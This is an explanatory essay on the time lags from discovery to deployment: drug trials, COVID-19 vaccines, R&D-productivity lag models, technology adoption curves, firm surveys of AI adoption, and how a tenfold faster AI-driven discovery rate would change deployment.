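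Trials in people have three phases. Phase I tests safety and dosage in a small group, phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Regulators then review the results. One of the nine studies timed each phase for biotechnology drugs between 1990 and 2003. In 2021, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, published more recent figures for all kinds of drugs, along with success rates.

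| Stage | Mean years, 1990–2003 | Mean years, 2011–2020 | Share that moved on, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1.6 | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase II | 2.4 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase III | 2.7 | 3.3 | 58% |
| Review | 1.3 | 1.3 | 91% |
| Whole path | 8.1 | 10.5 | 8% |

Of 100 drugs that enter phase I, about 52 reach phase II, 15 reach phase III and 8 win approval. Phase II has the highest failure rate, probably because it is usually the first real test of whether the idea behind the drug is right. The table gives no sign that trials have become faster, but it does not prove that they have become slower, because the two periods cover different mixes of drugs.

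A drug is not always available as soon as it is approved. Across 11 European countries, the average wait after approval ranged from 88 to 392 days while governments and companies settled prices and other formalities. These figures date from 2010.

News of a successful trial can reach doctors quickly. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined UpToDate, an online reference that more than a million clinicians use. Of the phase III trials that UpToDate cited, 75% appeared there within the year of publication. But in half of the specialties, it cited fewer than one in ten phase III trials.

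Guidelines take up research more slowly and selectively. The British research on returns to medical science found that the average lag from publication to guideline was 13 years for heart disease and 9 for mental health. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* counted 43.3 million medical papers published between 1990 and early 2019, of which guidelines and policy documents had cited only 16,752, or about one in 2,600. Most of the others were never meant to change a guideline directly, and many of the recent ones had had little time to do so.

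### What sets the length of each step

Biology sets a minimum length for many trials, because researchers have to wait for the outcome they want to measure. An antibiotic can cure an infection within days, whereas a drug for a chronic disease may take years to show a benefit. This is probably one reason the mean time from patent to launch is 8.5 years for drugs against infections and 15 years for drugs that act on the immune system. Regulators have also been more flexible where the need was urgent.

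Recruitment time depends much more on money than follow-up time does. Suppose a trial needs 1,000 patients and has to follow each for two years. If 40 hospitals each recruit one patient a month, recruitment takes 25 months and the whole trial takes just over four years. With 80 hospitals, recruitment takes half as long and the trial takes about three years. With unlimited hospitals, the trial would still need two years to follow the patients.

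Companies also pause between phases for financial reasons. Phase III is far more expensive than phase I, and most drugs fail, so companies usually wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next. This is sensible for the company, but it delays the drugs that succeed by months or years. Waiting also raises the cost of development. McNamee and colleagues cite an estimate that each new drug costs $1.4 billion in direct spending, or $2.6 billion including the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

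Regulations determine how much evidence a company needs to get a drug approved. American regulators let makers of HIV drugs apply for approval without completing large trials, and those drugs had the shortest phase III trials and total development times. Regulators can also save time without lowering the standard of evidence, for instance by reviewing each part of an application as soon as it is ready.

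Some of the delay that rules cause protects patients. For 25 years, doctors gave lidocaine to heart attack patients to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, without evidence that it worked. They adopted it quickly, and waiting for proper trials would have served patients better. The 13 celebrated treatments that later disappointed also show the risk of adopting a treatment too early, since each had impressive evidence at first.

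### How far COVID-19 shortened the path

COVID-19 vaccines are the best test of how much of the usual lag is avoidable, because money was plentiful and almost everyone wanted them quickly. In June 2020, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues asked in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* whether the usual 17 years could be cut to 17 months. Counting from 11 January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, 17 months would have ended in June 2021.

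Before the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccines had typically taken more than ten years to develop. British regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The FDA fully approved it in August 2021, 19 months after publication.

Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that developers normally take in order:

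- The American company Inovio continued its animal studies while running its phase I trial.
- At Oxford, Sarah Gilbert's team obtained ethical approval for its trial during preclinical work. It then planned a combined phase II and III trial with 5,000 people, drawing on safety data from its earlier vaccines.
- Moderna began testing its vaccine in people about two months after the sequence appeared, having initially skipped one stage of animal testing.
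- Several developers prepared to manufacture vaccines before they knew whether they worked.

Regulators followed the trials as they progressed instead of waiting for a finished application. Funders and ethics committees reviewed requests for these trials before all others. This resembled the development of penicillin, when doctors tested the drug while companies were still learning to make it.

Covid-19 vaccine trials were fast because the infection was widespread, which was also why the vaccines were urgent. A vaccine trial can end once enough participants have caught the disease to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. Pfizer's main trial began in late July 2020 and had recorded 170 cases by mid-November. If infections had been a tenth as common, a trial of the same size would have taken about ten times as long to record that many cases.

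Other steps took no time in 2020 because scientists had finished them earlier. Gilbert's group and Inovio had worked on vaccines against MERS, a related coronavirus. Gilbert's group had also developed a *platform*, a standard carrier into which researchers can insert genetic material from a new virus, and had planned how to respond to an unknown "Disease X". Moderna and BioNTech had spent years on vaccines made from messenger RNA. These vaccines depended partly on the 2005 discovery that chemically modified RNA can avoid setting off the body's defences. The lag from that discovery to first use was 15 years, close to the traditional figure.

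The 11 months are therefore best compared with the time from choosing a target to approval, which is usually well over ten years. Developers can shorten this stage by a factor of ten or more when the platform already exists, the disease is common and money is almost unlimited, but this case is not evidence that anyone can shorten the decades of research that come before it.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, estimated that success at this speed would cost many billions of dollars. By April 2020 there were 78 active vaccine projects, and at the usual failure rate of 90% or more, most of the money would go to projects that failed. Governments and charities accepted that risk because with each month of delay, more people died and much of the economy stayed shut. They would have less reason to accept it for an ordinary drug. Hanney and colleagues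 also note that lockdowns had closed many other laboratories, so concentrating on one disease took less from other research than it normally would. If health services tried to treat every new drug as an emergency, there would be queues again.

Developers also took some extra safety risks, but not all of them came from haste. In spring 2021, doctors linked the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine to a sometimes fatal clotting disorder that affected roughly one recipient in 100,000. A trial with tens of thousands of participants would probably have missed the disorder even if the trial had lasted for years. Longer trials are better at detecting harms that take time to develop, but very rare harms usually become apparent only after regulators authorize a product and large numbers of people use it.

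## Lags inferred from research spending and productivity

Few fields outside medicine have records that date each step from a finding to its use, so economists often estimate lags indirectly, from the time between an increase in research and a rise in a country's or industry's productivity. This method does not require knowing which discovery led to which product. Most estimates put the largest effect 12 to 24 years after the research, but these figures depend heavily on the choice of statistical model.

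Productivity in these studies usually means *total factor productivity*, which is output compared with all the labour, land, machinery and materials used to produce it. A farm's productivity rises if it grows more wheat from the same land, labour and fertiliser.

### Knowledge stocks and lag weights

To link research with productivity, economists treat knowledge as a stock that past research has built up:

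K(t) = Σ w(s)R(t − s)

Here K(t) is the *knowledge stock* in year t, and R(t − s) is research spending s years earlier. The weight w(s) is how much that spending counts towards the stock in year t, and Σ means adding up the results for every value of s.

The weights are the estimated lag distribution. They are low while scientists are still working, rise as people adopt the results, and fall as newer technologies replace those results, so they show both when research takes effect and how long the effect lasts.

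Suppose research has 20% of its effect after one year, 50% after two and 30% after three. Spending is 100 every year except 2000, when it is 200.

| Year | Knowledge stock | Productivity compared with 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100 | – |
| 2001 | 0.2 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 120 | 3.7% higher |
| 2002 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 150 | 8.4% higher |
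| 2003 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 130 | 5.4% higher |
| 2004 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 100 | The same |

The last column makes productivity proportional to K raised to a fixed power, a formula that *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) describes as typical. The power here is 0.2, so a 1% larger stock raises productivity by about 0.2%. In a real study, economists don't know the weights, so they search for the ones that best fit the records of spending and productivity.

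If spending had stayed at 200 after 2000, productivity would have levelled off in 2003, about 15% higher. Alston and Pardey point out that the same happens in any model in which knowledge eventually goes out of use, so productivity keeps growing only if research does.

### Academic papers and manufacturing

Published papers are a more direct measure of discoveries than spending is. In a 1990 study, the economist James Adams used counts of academic papers to estimate accumulated scientific knowledge, then compared these estimates with productivity in American manufacturing industries. He found that academic science took about 20 years to affect productivity.

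Adams later led the study, described earlier, in which papers most commonly cited other papers about 3 years old. The difference between 3 years and 20 gives a rough idea of how long it takes, after other scientists have noticed a finding, for somebody to turn it into a product or process and for factories to adopt it.

### Fifty years of effects from farm research

Agriculture has the best data for this method, because American governments have recorded their spending on farm research since the 19th century. *Research Lags Revisited* (Alston, Pardey and Ruttan, 2008) reports an analysis of farm productivity in 48 US states from 1949 to 2002, using research spending back to 1890. In the preferred model, a year's spending had its largest effect on productivity 24 years later. Most of the effect was over within 35 years, and all of it within 50.

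Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025), in *R&D lags in economic models*, compared several models on long-run US farm data and again preferred a 50-year curve. *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective* replicates part of the state-level analysis with a different measure of productivity and finds a very similar curve. These results support one another less than they seem to, because they all come from US farming and use closely related methods.

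The history of crop breeding makes a long lag plausible. Breeders cross plants, grow the offspring in trials, select the best and multiply the seed, which takes 5 to 10 years or more. Farmers often take another 5 to 10 years to adopt the new variety, partly because it has to suit their soil and climate. In Mexico, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug cut the time needed to develop a wheat variety from about 10 years to 5 by growing two generations a year at different sites, but this did not speed up adoption.

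Varieties also remain useful as parents after farmers stop growing them. Alston and colleagues traced the ancestry of Pioneer 2375, a wheat variety released in 1989 that became one of the most popular in the United States. Of its 133 documented ancestors, 31 dated from before 1920. Farmers were therefore still benefiting from some breeding work done 70 years earlier.

Genetically modified crops allow a more direct check. According to WIPO, they took an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Genetically modified cotton then took roughly 10 years to cover 80% of American cotton cropland, so a typical crop that spread at that pace would reach 80% about 26 years after the discovery. That is close to the 24-year peak, although the 24 years are counted from when governments spend the money, which is before the discovery. The comparison is also imperfect because companies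 developed many of the crops and regulators examined them unusually closely. South African farmers reached 80% in five years, which WIPO attributes partly to simpler approval procedures.

### The dispute over industrial research

Most studies of industrial research, by contrast, add each year's spending to the knowledge stock immediately and then assume the stock loses a fixed share of its value every year, usually 15%. Research therefore has its largest effect in the year a company pays for it. After 5 years, 44% of the effect remains, and after 10 years, 20%. By year 24, when the farm curve peaks, only 2% is left.

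Alston and colleagues call models "fundamentally implausible" if they leave no time for doing the research, developing a product or persuading anyone to use it. Such models are still common. Alston and Pardey cite a review of 1,464 estimates of the returns to industrial research, 88% of which assumed no delay before research took effect.

The delay is surely not zero, since even Project Hindsight and Mansfield's surveys, whose methods favoured short lags, found delays of several years. But the farm curve may overstate the delay in much of industry. A company that spends most of its research budget on improving next year's model does not have to wait for a growing season or adapt its product to each region's soil.

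The two sides are also partly measuring different things. A company's research loses value to the company when competitors copy it or invent something better, and the profits from it may realistically fall by 15% a year. The rest of the economy can keep benefiting from the same knowledge for decades, including through the competitors' products.

### Why many lag curves fit the same data

Research spending and productivity have both risen for most of the past century, and this makes it hard to tell one lag from another. If spending grows at a constant rate g, then spending s years ago was R(t)/(1 + g)^s. The knowledge stock becomes

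K(t) = R(t) × Σ w(s)/(1 + g)^s

The sum does not depend on t, so the stock grows at the rate g whatever the weights are, and a lag of 5 years fits the data exactly as well as a lag of 25. Researchers can estimate the lag only from changes in the growth rate of spending, and most countries have had few large changes.

Thirtle, Piesse and Schimmelpfennig (2008), in *Modeling the length and shape of the R&D lag*, had this problem with British farming. Research spending 12 years earlier accounted for 98% of the variation in productivity between 1953 and 2005, but average farm size, with no lag, accounted for 94% on its own. In one of their models, the effect of research spending peaked at 3 and 20 years and was not significant in years 11 to 17, when it was largest in most of their other models. This model fitted the data nearly as well as a single-peaked alternative, though they eventually preferred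 a model with one peak.

The timing of Britain's slowdown also fits poorly with a 12-year lag. Farm productivity grew by almost 2% a year until 1983 and by only 0.2% a year afterwards. Thirtle and colleagues link the slowdown to severe cuts in research spending that began in 1982. With a 12-year lag, however, most of the effect of those cuts should have appeared in the 1990s, so something else probably caused at least the start of the slowdown.

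The American estimate also depends on the model. The peak came at year 24 when the researchers related the logarithm of productivity to the logarithm of the knowledge stock, but at year 13 when they used the plain values. They preferred the logarithmic model because it fitted better and agreed better with what they already knew about farm research. Alston and Pardey acknowledge that such prior knowledge is decisive, because very different curves give similar statistical results. They quote a 1979 warning from the economist Zvi Griliches "not to expect the data to answer such fine questions".

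These models also normally use the same weights for the whole period, so they can't show whether lags have become shorter. Parts of the farm lag may have shortened. The average age of the wheat varieties on American farms, weighted by area, fell from 36 years in 1919 to 9 in 2019. A model with fixed weights would average the slow early decades with the faster recent ones.

### Unexpected changes in US research funding

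One way to avoid the problem of rising trends is to study sudden changes in funding. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined the research budgets that Congress approved for five large agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They read budget documents, speeches and committee reports to find out why each of 257 significant changes between 1947 and 2019 occurred. They excluded 46 changes, such as stimulus spending in a recession, that responded to short-term economic conditions, because those conditions could themselves have affected productivity.

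They then estimated a separate equation for every quarter up to 15 years after a change. In simplified form, it is

y(t + h) = c(h) + γ(h)z(t) + controls

Here z(t) is the change in funding at time t, and y(t + h) is productivity h later. The controls remove the influence of earlier productivity, earlier research and other economic conditions. γ(h) measures how much productivity at that time depends on the funding change, and plotting it against h shows the delay. Unlike a knowledge-stock model, this method does not require the economist to choose a lag curve in advance.

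After an increase in civilian research funding, the effects appeared in a plausible order:

| Effect | Years after Congress approved the funding |
|---|---|
| Research spending reached its peak | About 6 |
| The number of researchers rose | 3 to 8 |
| An index of valuable patents rose | 7 to 13 |
| Business productivity clearly rose | 8 to 15 |

After an increase in funding that raised the government's accumulated research capital by 1% at its peak, productivity hardly changed for several years. By year 15 it was about 0.2% higher. Much of the delay came before the research, because the agencies took years to spend the money. The clear gains in productivity began only about two years after spending peaked, although some of the research had started well before the peak.

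Productivity was still near its highest level when the study's 15-year period ended, so the results cannot show when the effect peaks. They are compatible with a peak at year 24, as in farming, but do not confirm one.

Some of the gain may not have come from research, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and other infrastructure after civilian research funding rose. Fieldhouse and Mertens remove the estimated contribution of infrastructure and still find a substantial effect from research. They also find a similar gain in productivity when they leave out NASA, whose budget had some of the largest changes, but that estimate is much less certain.

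Defence research produced no detectable long-run gain within 15 years. Secrecy may have kept civilian companies from using the results, or the benefits may take longer to appear. More of the money also went to developing equipment rather than basic research.

### What productivity adds to the evidence on lags

These lags start with spending, so they include the years of research before a discovery. Some spending is meant only to maintain current harvests. Rust fungi, for example, evolve to attack wheat varieties that once resisted them, so breeders have to keep developing new varieties to prevent harvests from falling. That work is valuable, but it does not appear as growth in productivity figures.

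Farm productivity also excludes improvements to the environment and people's health. Similarly, a medical discovery that helps retired people live longer may add little to business productivity, so this method provides little information about the lag for much of medicine.

Despite these weaknesses, productivity studies measure economic effects, which patent citations do not. Productivity rises only when people produce more from the same resources. These studies can also detect the effects of research that spread without patents, and they include spending on failed projects, which histories of successful inventions leave out.

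Studies linking research spending to productivity find large effects. In 2002, productivity growth since 1949 accounted for 61% of the value of American farm output, or about $107 billion, many times what governments were spending on farm research. Wang and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar spent on farm research brings $18 in benefits. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute at least a fifth of the growth in American business productivity since the Second World War to civilian government research.

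A long lag also means a country can neglect research for years before the damage becomes visible. Alston and colleagues warned in 2008 that even an immediate reform of farm research policy might have little effect on productivity before the middle decades of this century.

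## From first use to widespread use

Productivity figures combine the years people take to adopt a technology with the years of research before it. Economists have also studied adoption separately, using records of who planted a crop, installed telephones or bought cars. They find that countries now start using new technologies much sooner after invention than they did in the 19th century. Widespread use can still take decades after first use.

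### The S-shaped adoption curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn across American states. In a typical state, farmers planted it on a small share of their corn land at first, switched rapidly for some years, and then slowed down as fewer were left to switch. Later researchers found the same S shape for many other technologies. The usual formula is the logistic curve, which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, write as

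Y(t) = δ₁ / (1 + e^(−(δ₂ + δ₃t)))

Y(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year t. δ₁ is the share who will eventually adopt it, δ₂ sets how early the curve rises, and δ₃ sets how steeply. Rearranging the formula gives the ratio of people who have adopted to people who will adopt later:

Y / (δ₁ − Y) = e^(δ₂ + δ₃t)

When 10% of eventual users have adopted, this ratio is 1/9. At 90% it is 9, so it grows 81-fold. That takes ln(81)/δ₃ years, or about 4.4/δ₃. If δ₃ is 0.4, going from 10% to 90% takes 11 years.

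| Share of eventual users who have adopted | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since the 1% mark | 0 | 6 | 11.5 | 17 | 23 |

Researchers have two main explanations for the S-shaped adoption curve. In one, people wait to see how a technology works for others, so each new user encourages more to follow. In the other, some users would gain more than others, and those who would gain least wait until the price falls. Both processes can produce an S, so fitting a curve to past data doesn't show which one occurred. Publicity might speed up the first process but would do little for the second. The curve is also better for describing the past than for forecasting, since nobody knows in advance where adoption will level off.

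The speed of adoption varies between countries even for the same crop. According to WIPO, genetically modified soybeans took 2 years to cover 80% of soybean land in Bolivia, 7 in the United States and 20 in Canada.

Household goods have spread faster over time. WIPO describes a study of 31 electrical products introduced in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the twentieth century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved, partly because incomes had risen.

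### When a country starts and how much it uses

An S-curve shows the number of adopters but not how much they use the technology. Economists who compare countries therefore estimate both the *adoption lag*, which is the number of years from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country, and the *intensity of use*, which is how much of it the country goes on to use, after allowing for income. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes intensity, as telephone lines and kilowatt-hours do.

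The best-known estimates of adoption lags come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies included steamships, railways, telephones, cars, electricity and personal computers. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention.

Comin and Hobijn did not look up the first steamship or telephone in each country. They inferred the date from how use grew later, with an equation that in simplified form is

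log(use) = a + bt + c ln(t − T)

T is the year the country adopted the technology, a sets the level of use, and b is the long-run growth rate. In year t, use grows by about b + c/(t − T), so growth is high just after adoption and then slows. If c is 1, the second term adds about 20 percentage points to annual growth after 5 years but only 2 after 50. A country whose growth is still slowing sharply therefore probably adopted the technology recently.

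In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the estimated adoption dates for merchant steam and motor ships are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The lags, counted from a 1788 steamboat patent, range from 25 to 171 years.

These dates are when a typical pattern of growth would have begun, so they can differ from the actual first use. The method also works badly where other events disrupted growth. Japan lost almost its entire merchant fleet in the Second World War, and the equation explains only 14% of the variation in its shipping. For nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs in the draft, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped those pairs, some of which involved African countries that had been through decolonisation or civil war.

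### Why adoption lags have fallen

Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries, from the spindles of 1779 to the 4G mobile networks of 2009. The average lag was 41 years. They report that it fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, but the second figure does not match their detailed results. The only two technologies in those results from after 2000, 3G and 4G, have average lags of 7 and 2 years. The 15-year figure is much closer to the average for all technologies invented since 1950, which is 16.5 years when each technology is weighted by the number of countries with a usable estimate. The averages below use the same weighting.

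| Technologies | Years of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| 18 older technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors | 1779–1924 | 55 years |
| Oxygen steelmaking, kidney and liver transplants, heart surgery | 1950–1968 | 15 years |
| Solar power, electric cars, wind power | 1954–1978 | 39 years |
| Mobile phones, personal computers, the internet, 2G, 3G, 4G | 1973–2009 | 10 years |

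Digital products account for only part of the fall. Without them, the average since 1950 would be 27 years, still about half the earlier figure. Comin and Hobijn also found that lags were falling long before computers. Adoption lags shrank by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology appeared, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950.

But the comparison probably exaggerates how much faster countries now adopt technology. Each surgery estimate covers only 16 to 24 countries, most of them probably rich, and rich countries tend to adopt early. The recent figures are also lower because the data end in 2023. A country's measured lag for 4G therefore cannot exceed 14 years, whereas some lags for ships reached 180.

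The start dates are inconsistent too. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the silicon cell of 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973. They date 2G, 3G and 4G from when a company first offered the service to the public, which leaves out the years engineers spent developing it. They also count everyone within reach of a 2G, 3G or 4G signal as a user, whether or not the person has a phone.

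Existing networks explain the very short lags of recent years better than they explain the long decline in lags. An operator could add 4G to masts and cables that were already in place. Solar power had no such advantage, and its average lag of 56 years is longer than the telephone's 51.

### The gap in intensity

Poorer countries have closed much of the gap in when they start using a technology, but not in how much they use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies and finds that non-Western countries used them 47% as intensively as Western ones. The difference was larger for newer technologies than for those from 200 years ago. In the paper's model, the spread of technology accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000. Late adoption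 mattered most in the 19th century, and less intensive use mattered most in the 20th.

Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The figure is about 24% for cars, 28% for telephones and 44% for the internet, but 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. They interpret the 3G and 4G figures as a sign that the gap is closing.

This result is encouraging, but it rests on three generations of one technology, all measured by coverage. Because the estimates adjust for income, a poor country with nearly full coverage can score higher than a rich one. Access to the newest networks is still very unequal, with 5G available to 12% of Africans and 74% of Europeans in 2023.

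### Generative AI and technologies that need new infrastructure

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, reached new countries even faster than 4G. WIPO reports that people in nearly every country had used ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. The American share of traffic to generative AI services fell from over 70% at launch to about 25% within a month, and by mid-2023 ChatGPT had roughly 500 million monthly users.

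ChatGPT could spread in a few days because the slowest steps were already complete. People could use it on phones and computers they owned, over internet connections they already paid for, and often at no extra cost. The few days are also counted from the release of a finished product. Counting from the first language models would add years.

Electric cars need charging stations and enough grid capacity, and their average adoption lag is 37 years. Genetically modified crops spread through existing seed companies and farms, but only after years of development and regulatory review. Many energy technologies took decades to get from prototype to mass market. A chatbot's fast start is therefore poor evidence of how soon a new battery or steelmaking process would reach users.

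### Reorganising factories for electricity

Even after the equipment arrives, users may have to change how they work before they gain much from it. The standard example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 article. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899 and did not reach half until around 1920.

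In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but changed the work little.

The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own electric motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up along a shaft, and could stop one without stopping the others. They could also use lighter, single-storey buildings. But this meant redesigning the factory, and owners had little reason to scrap a building and machinery that still worked. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations.

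An adoption lag does not measure how long a technology takes to go from first use to widespread use. Fink and colleagues estimate that the first countries to adopt electricity did so almost as soon as the first power stations opened.

### How deeply firms use AI

Generative AI may require similar changes, so the number of people who have tried it is a poor measure of its economic effect. Surveys of American use give very different results, largely because they measure different things. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares several. In one, between August 2024 and November 2025, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% to 41%, and the share of adults using it outside work rose from 36% to 50%.

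Firms report less use. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI of any kind. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and this change in the question, rather than growth in use, raised the figure to about 18%.

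Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey ending on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7% over the six most recent surveys as of late October, as Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

The figure is higher among businesses in the transaction records of Ramp, a company that handles business payments, where 55.9% paid for AI in September 2026 (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). These firms may well be quicker than average to buy new software. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports Ramp's figure as more than half of all businesses, though it covers only those in Ramp's records.

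If adoption follows a logistic curve and every firm eventually adopts AI, the rise in the Census figures from 17.3% to 24.6% in eleven months implies a δ₃ of about 0.5. Going from 10% to 90% of firms would then take about nine years, an ordinary speed for a successful technology and similar to that of genetically modified cotton in the United States. This estimate is rough because eleven months of data cannot establish the shape of the curve, and better models could make it steeper.

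Most firms that use AI use it in only part of their work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52%, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Workers used generative AI mainly for writing, finding information and analysing documents. Two-thirds of the firms used AI only to help with existing tasks, not to replace them or create new ones. Only about one in ten businesses responded to the survey, so the exact shares are uncertain.

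*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey came out in February 2026, so the answers predate this year's models and may understate what firms get from AI now.

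## What a tenfold faster discovery rate would do to deployment

If AI let scientists make discoveries ten times as fast, the number of technologies deployed each year would eventually rise, but the faster discovery rate would not by itself shorten the lag between a discovery and its deployment. How soon patients or farmers noticed the increase would depend on how much of that lag AI could also remove, and most of the disagreement is about how much it could.

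### The effect of the discovery rate alone

The number of technologies deployed in a year depends on how many discoveries people made in each earlier year, and on what share of discoveries take exactly that long to reach users:

D(t) = ∫ S(t − τ)g(τ)dτ

D(t) is the number of discoveries deployed per year at time t, S(t − τ) is the discovery rate τ years earlier, and g(τ) is the lag distribution. The integral adds up the contributions of all past years. S includes only discoveries that eventually reach deployment.

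The following example is illustrative. Lags run from a discovery to use by a tenth of potential users, and follow the same gamma distribution as in the earlier patent example, with a shape of 4 and a mean of 20 years. The discovery rate has long been constant. At year 0 it rises tenfold and stays there, while the lags remain as they were. If G(t) is the share of lags no longer than t years, the new deployment rate divided by the old one is

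1 + 9G(t), where G(t) = 1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6) and x = t/5

The 1 is the flow of technologies that would have arrived anyway, and 9G(t) is the part of the extra flow that has had time to arrive.

| Years since discoveries rose tenfold | Share of lags this short or shorter | Deployments per year, compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 14% | 2.3 times |
| 20 | 57% | 6.1 times |
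| 30 | 85% | 8.6 times |
| 40 | 96% | 9.6 times |

By year 10, scientists have made as many discoveries as they would have made in a century at the old rate, but only about 3.8% of them are in use. The public has received about 13.4 years' worth of new technologies in that decade instead of the usual 10, mostly from discoveries made before the surge. The share of the decade's discoveries in use reaches 35% in year 20 and 73% in year 30.

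The rate of deployment therefore rises almost tenfold, but this takes about 40 years, and the average lag for each technology is still 20 years. The early increase depends mostly on the shortest lags. A field where many discoveries reach users within two or three years, as in some kinds of software, would show a rise quickly even if its average lag were long.

### Speeding up only some of the stages

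AI would probably also shorten some stages. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests picturing any scientific or engineering problem as a pie chart of what slows it down, such as a shortage of insight or the routine work of cleaning data. AI can shrink some slices much more than others.

Suppose 12 of the 20 years are research and design, which AI makes ten times as fast, and the other 8 are trials and construction, which it cannot speed up. The lag falls to 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 years, so deployment is 2.2 times as fast. Even if research and design took no time, the lag would be 8 years.

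Shortening the lag by a factor of 2.2 would still make a large difference in the first decade. If every discovery made after year 0 had this shorter lag, and the distribution of lags kept the same shape, deployments in year 10 would run at about 7 times the old rate instead of 2.3 times. About 23% of the decade's discoveries would be in use by then, instead of 3.8%.

Faster research also makes the remaining stages more important. Halving the 8 fixed years would shorten the original lag by a fifth, from 20 years to 16, but the new lag by more than two-fifths, from 9.2 years to 5.2.

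A large overall gain is harder to achieve when there are many bottlenecks. In the Works in Progress podcast episode *Will AI solve medicine?*, Jacob Trefethen and Saloni Dattani discuss the bottlenecks in medicine, including animal models, drug safety, manufacturing, research funding, and trust and ambition. Suppose ten such bottlenecks each added two years. Making five of them ten times as fast would cut the lag from 20 years to 11, and getting it below four years would require speeding up nine. This is compatible with optimism about particular diseases. In 2025, Trefethen published blog posts arguing both that AI will not suddenly lead to a cure for Alzheimer's and that it could help lead to one.

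The same arithmetic may limit the discovery rate itself. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) analyses a laboratory with a fixed budget and many research tasks. He assumes that slow tasks hold back fast ones about as strongly as in Amdahl's law, which gives a computer system's overall speedup when only some of its parts get faster.

In one of his examples, machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Research then becomes only 2.25 times as fast. The laboratory can spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which makes them 1.5 times as productive, and it gains another factor of 1.5 because the machine tasks no longer take any time. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, research could become at most 4 times as fast. For a tenfold increase, AI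 would have to take over about half of those tasks, however intelligent it was. If it took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times.

Jones estimates the strength of these bottlenecks partly from an earlier study of research teams in hundreds of fields. That study varied the people on a team rather than the machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. But the model gives good reason to expect large differences between fields. A tenfold rate is easy to imagine in pure mathematics, where AI could take over nearly all the work, but less so in particle physics or drug development, where much of the work consists of experiments.

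### Queues for testing

Testing time stays fixed at 8 years only if there is room to test everything. If a health system can test 100 new drugs a year and researchers start producing 1,000, the queue grows by 900 a year. After a decade, 9,000 drugs are waiting, and the last one in line will wait 90 years. The lag has become much longer, and the number of drugs deployed per year has not risen.

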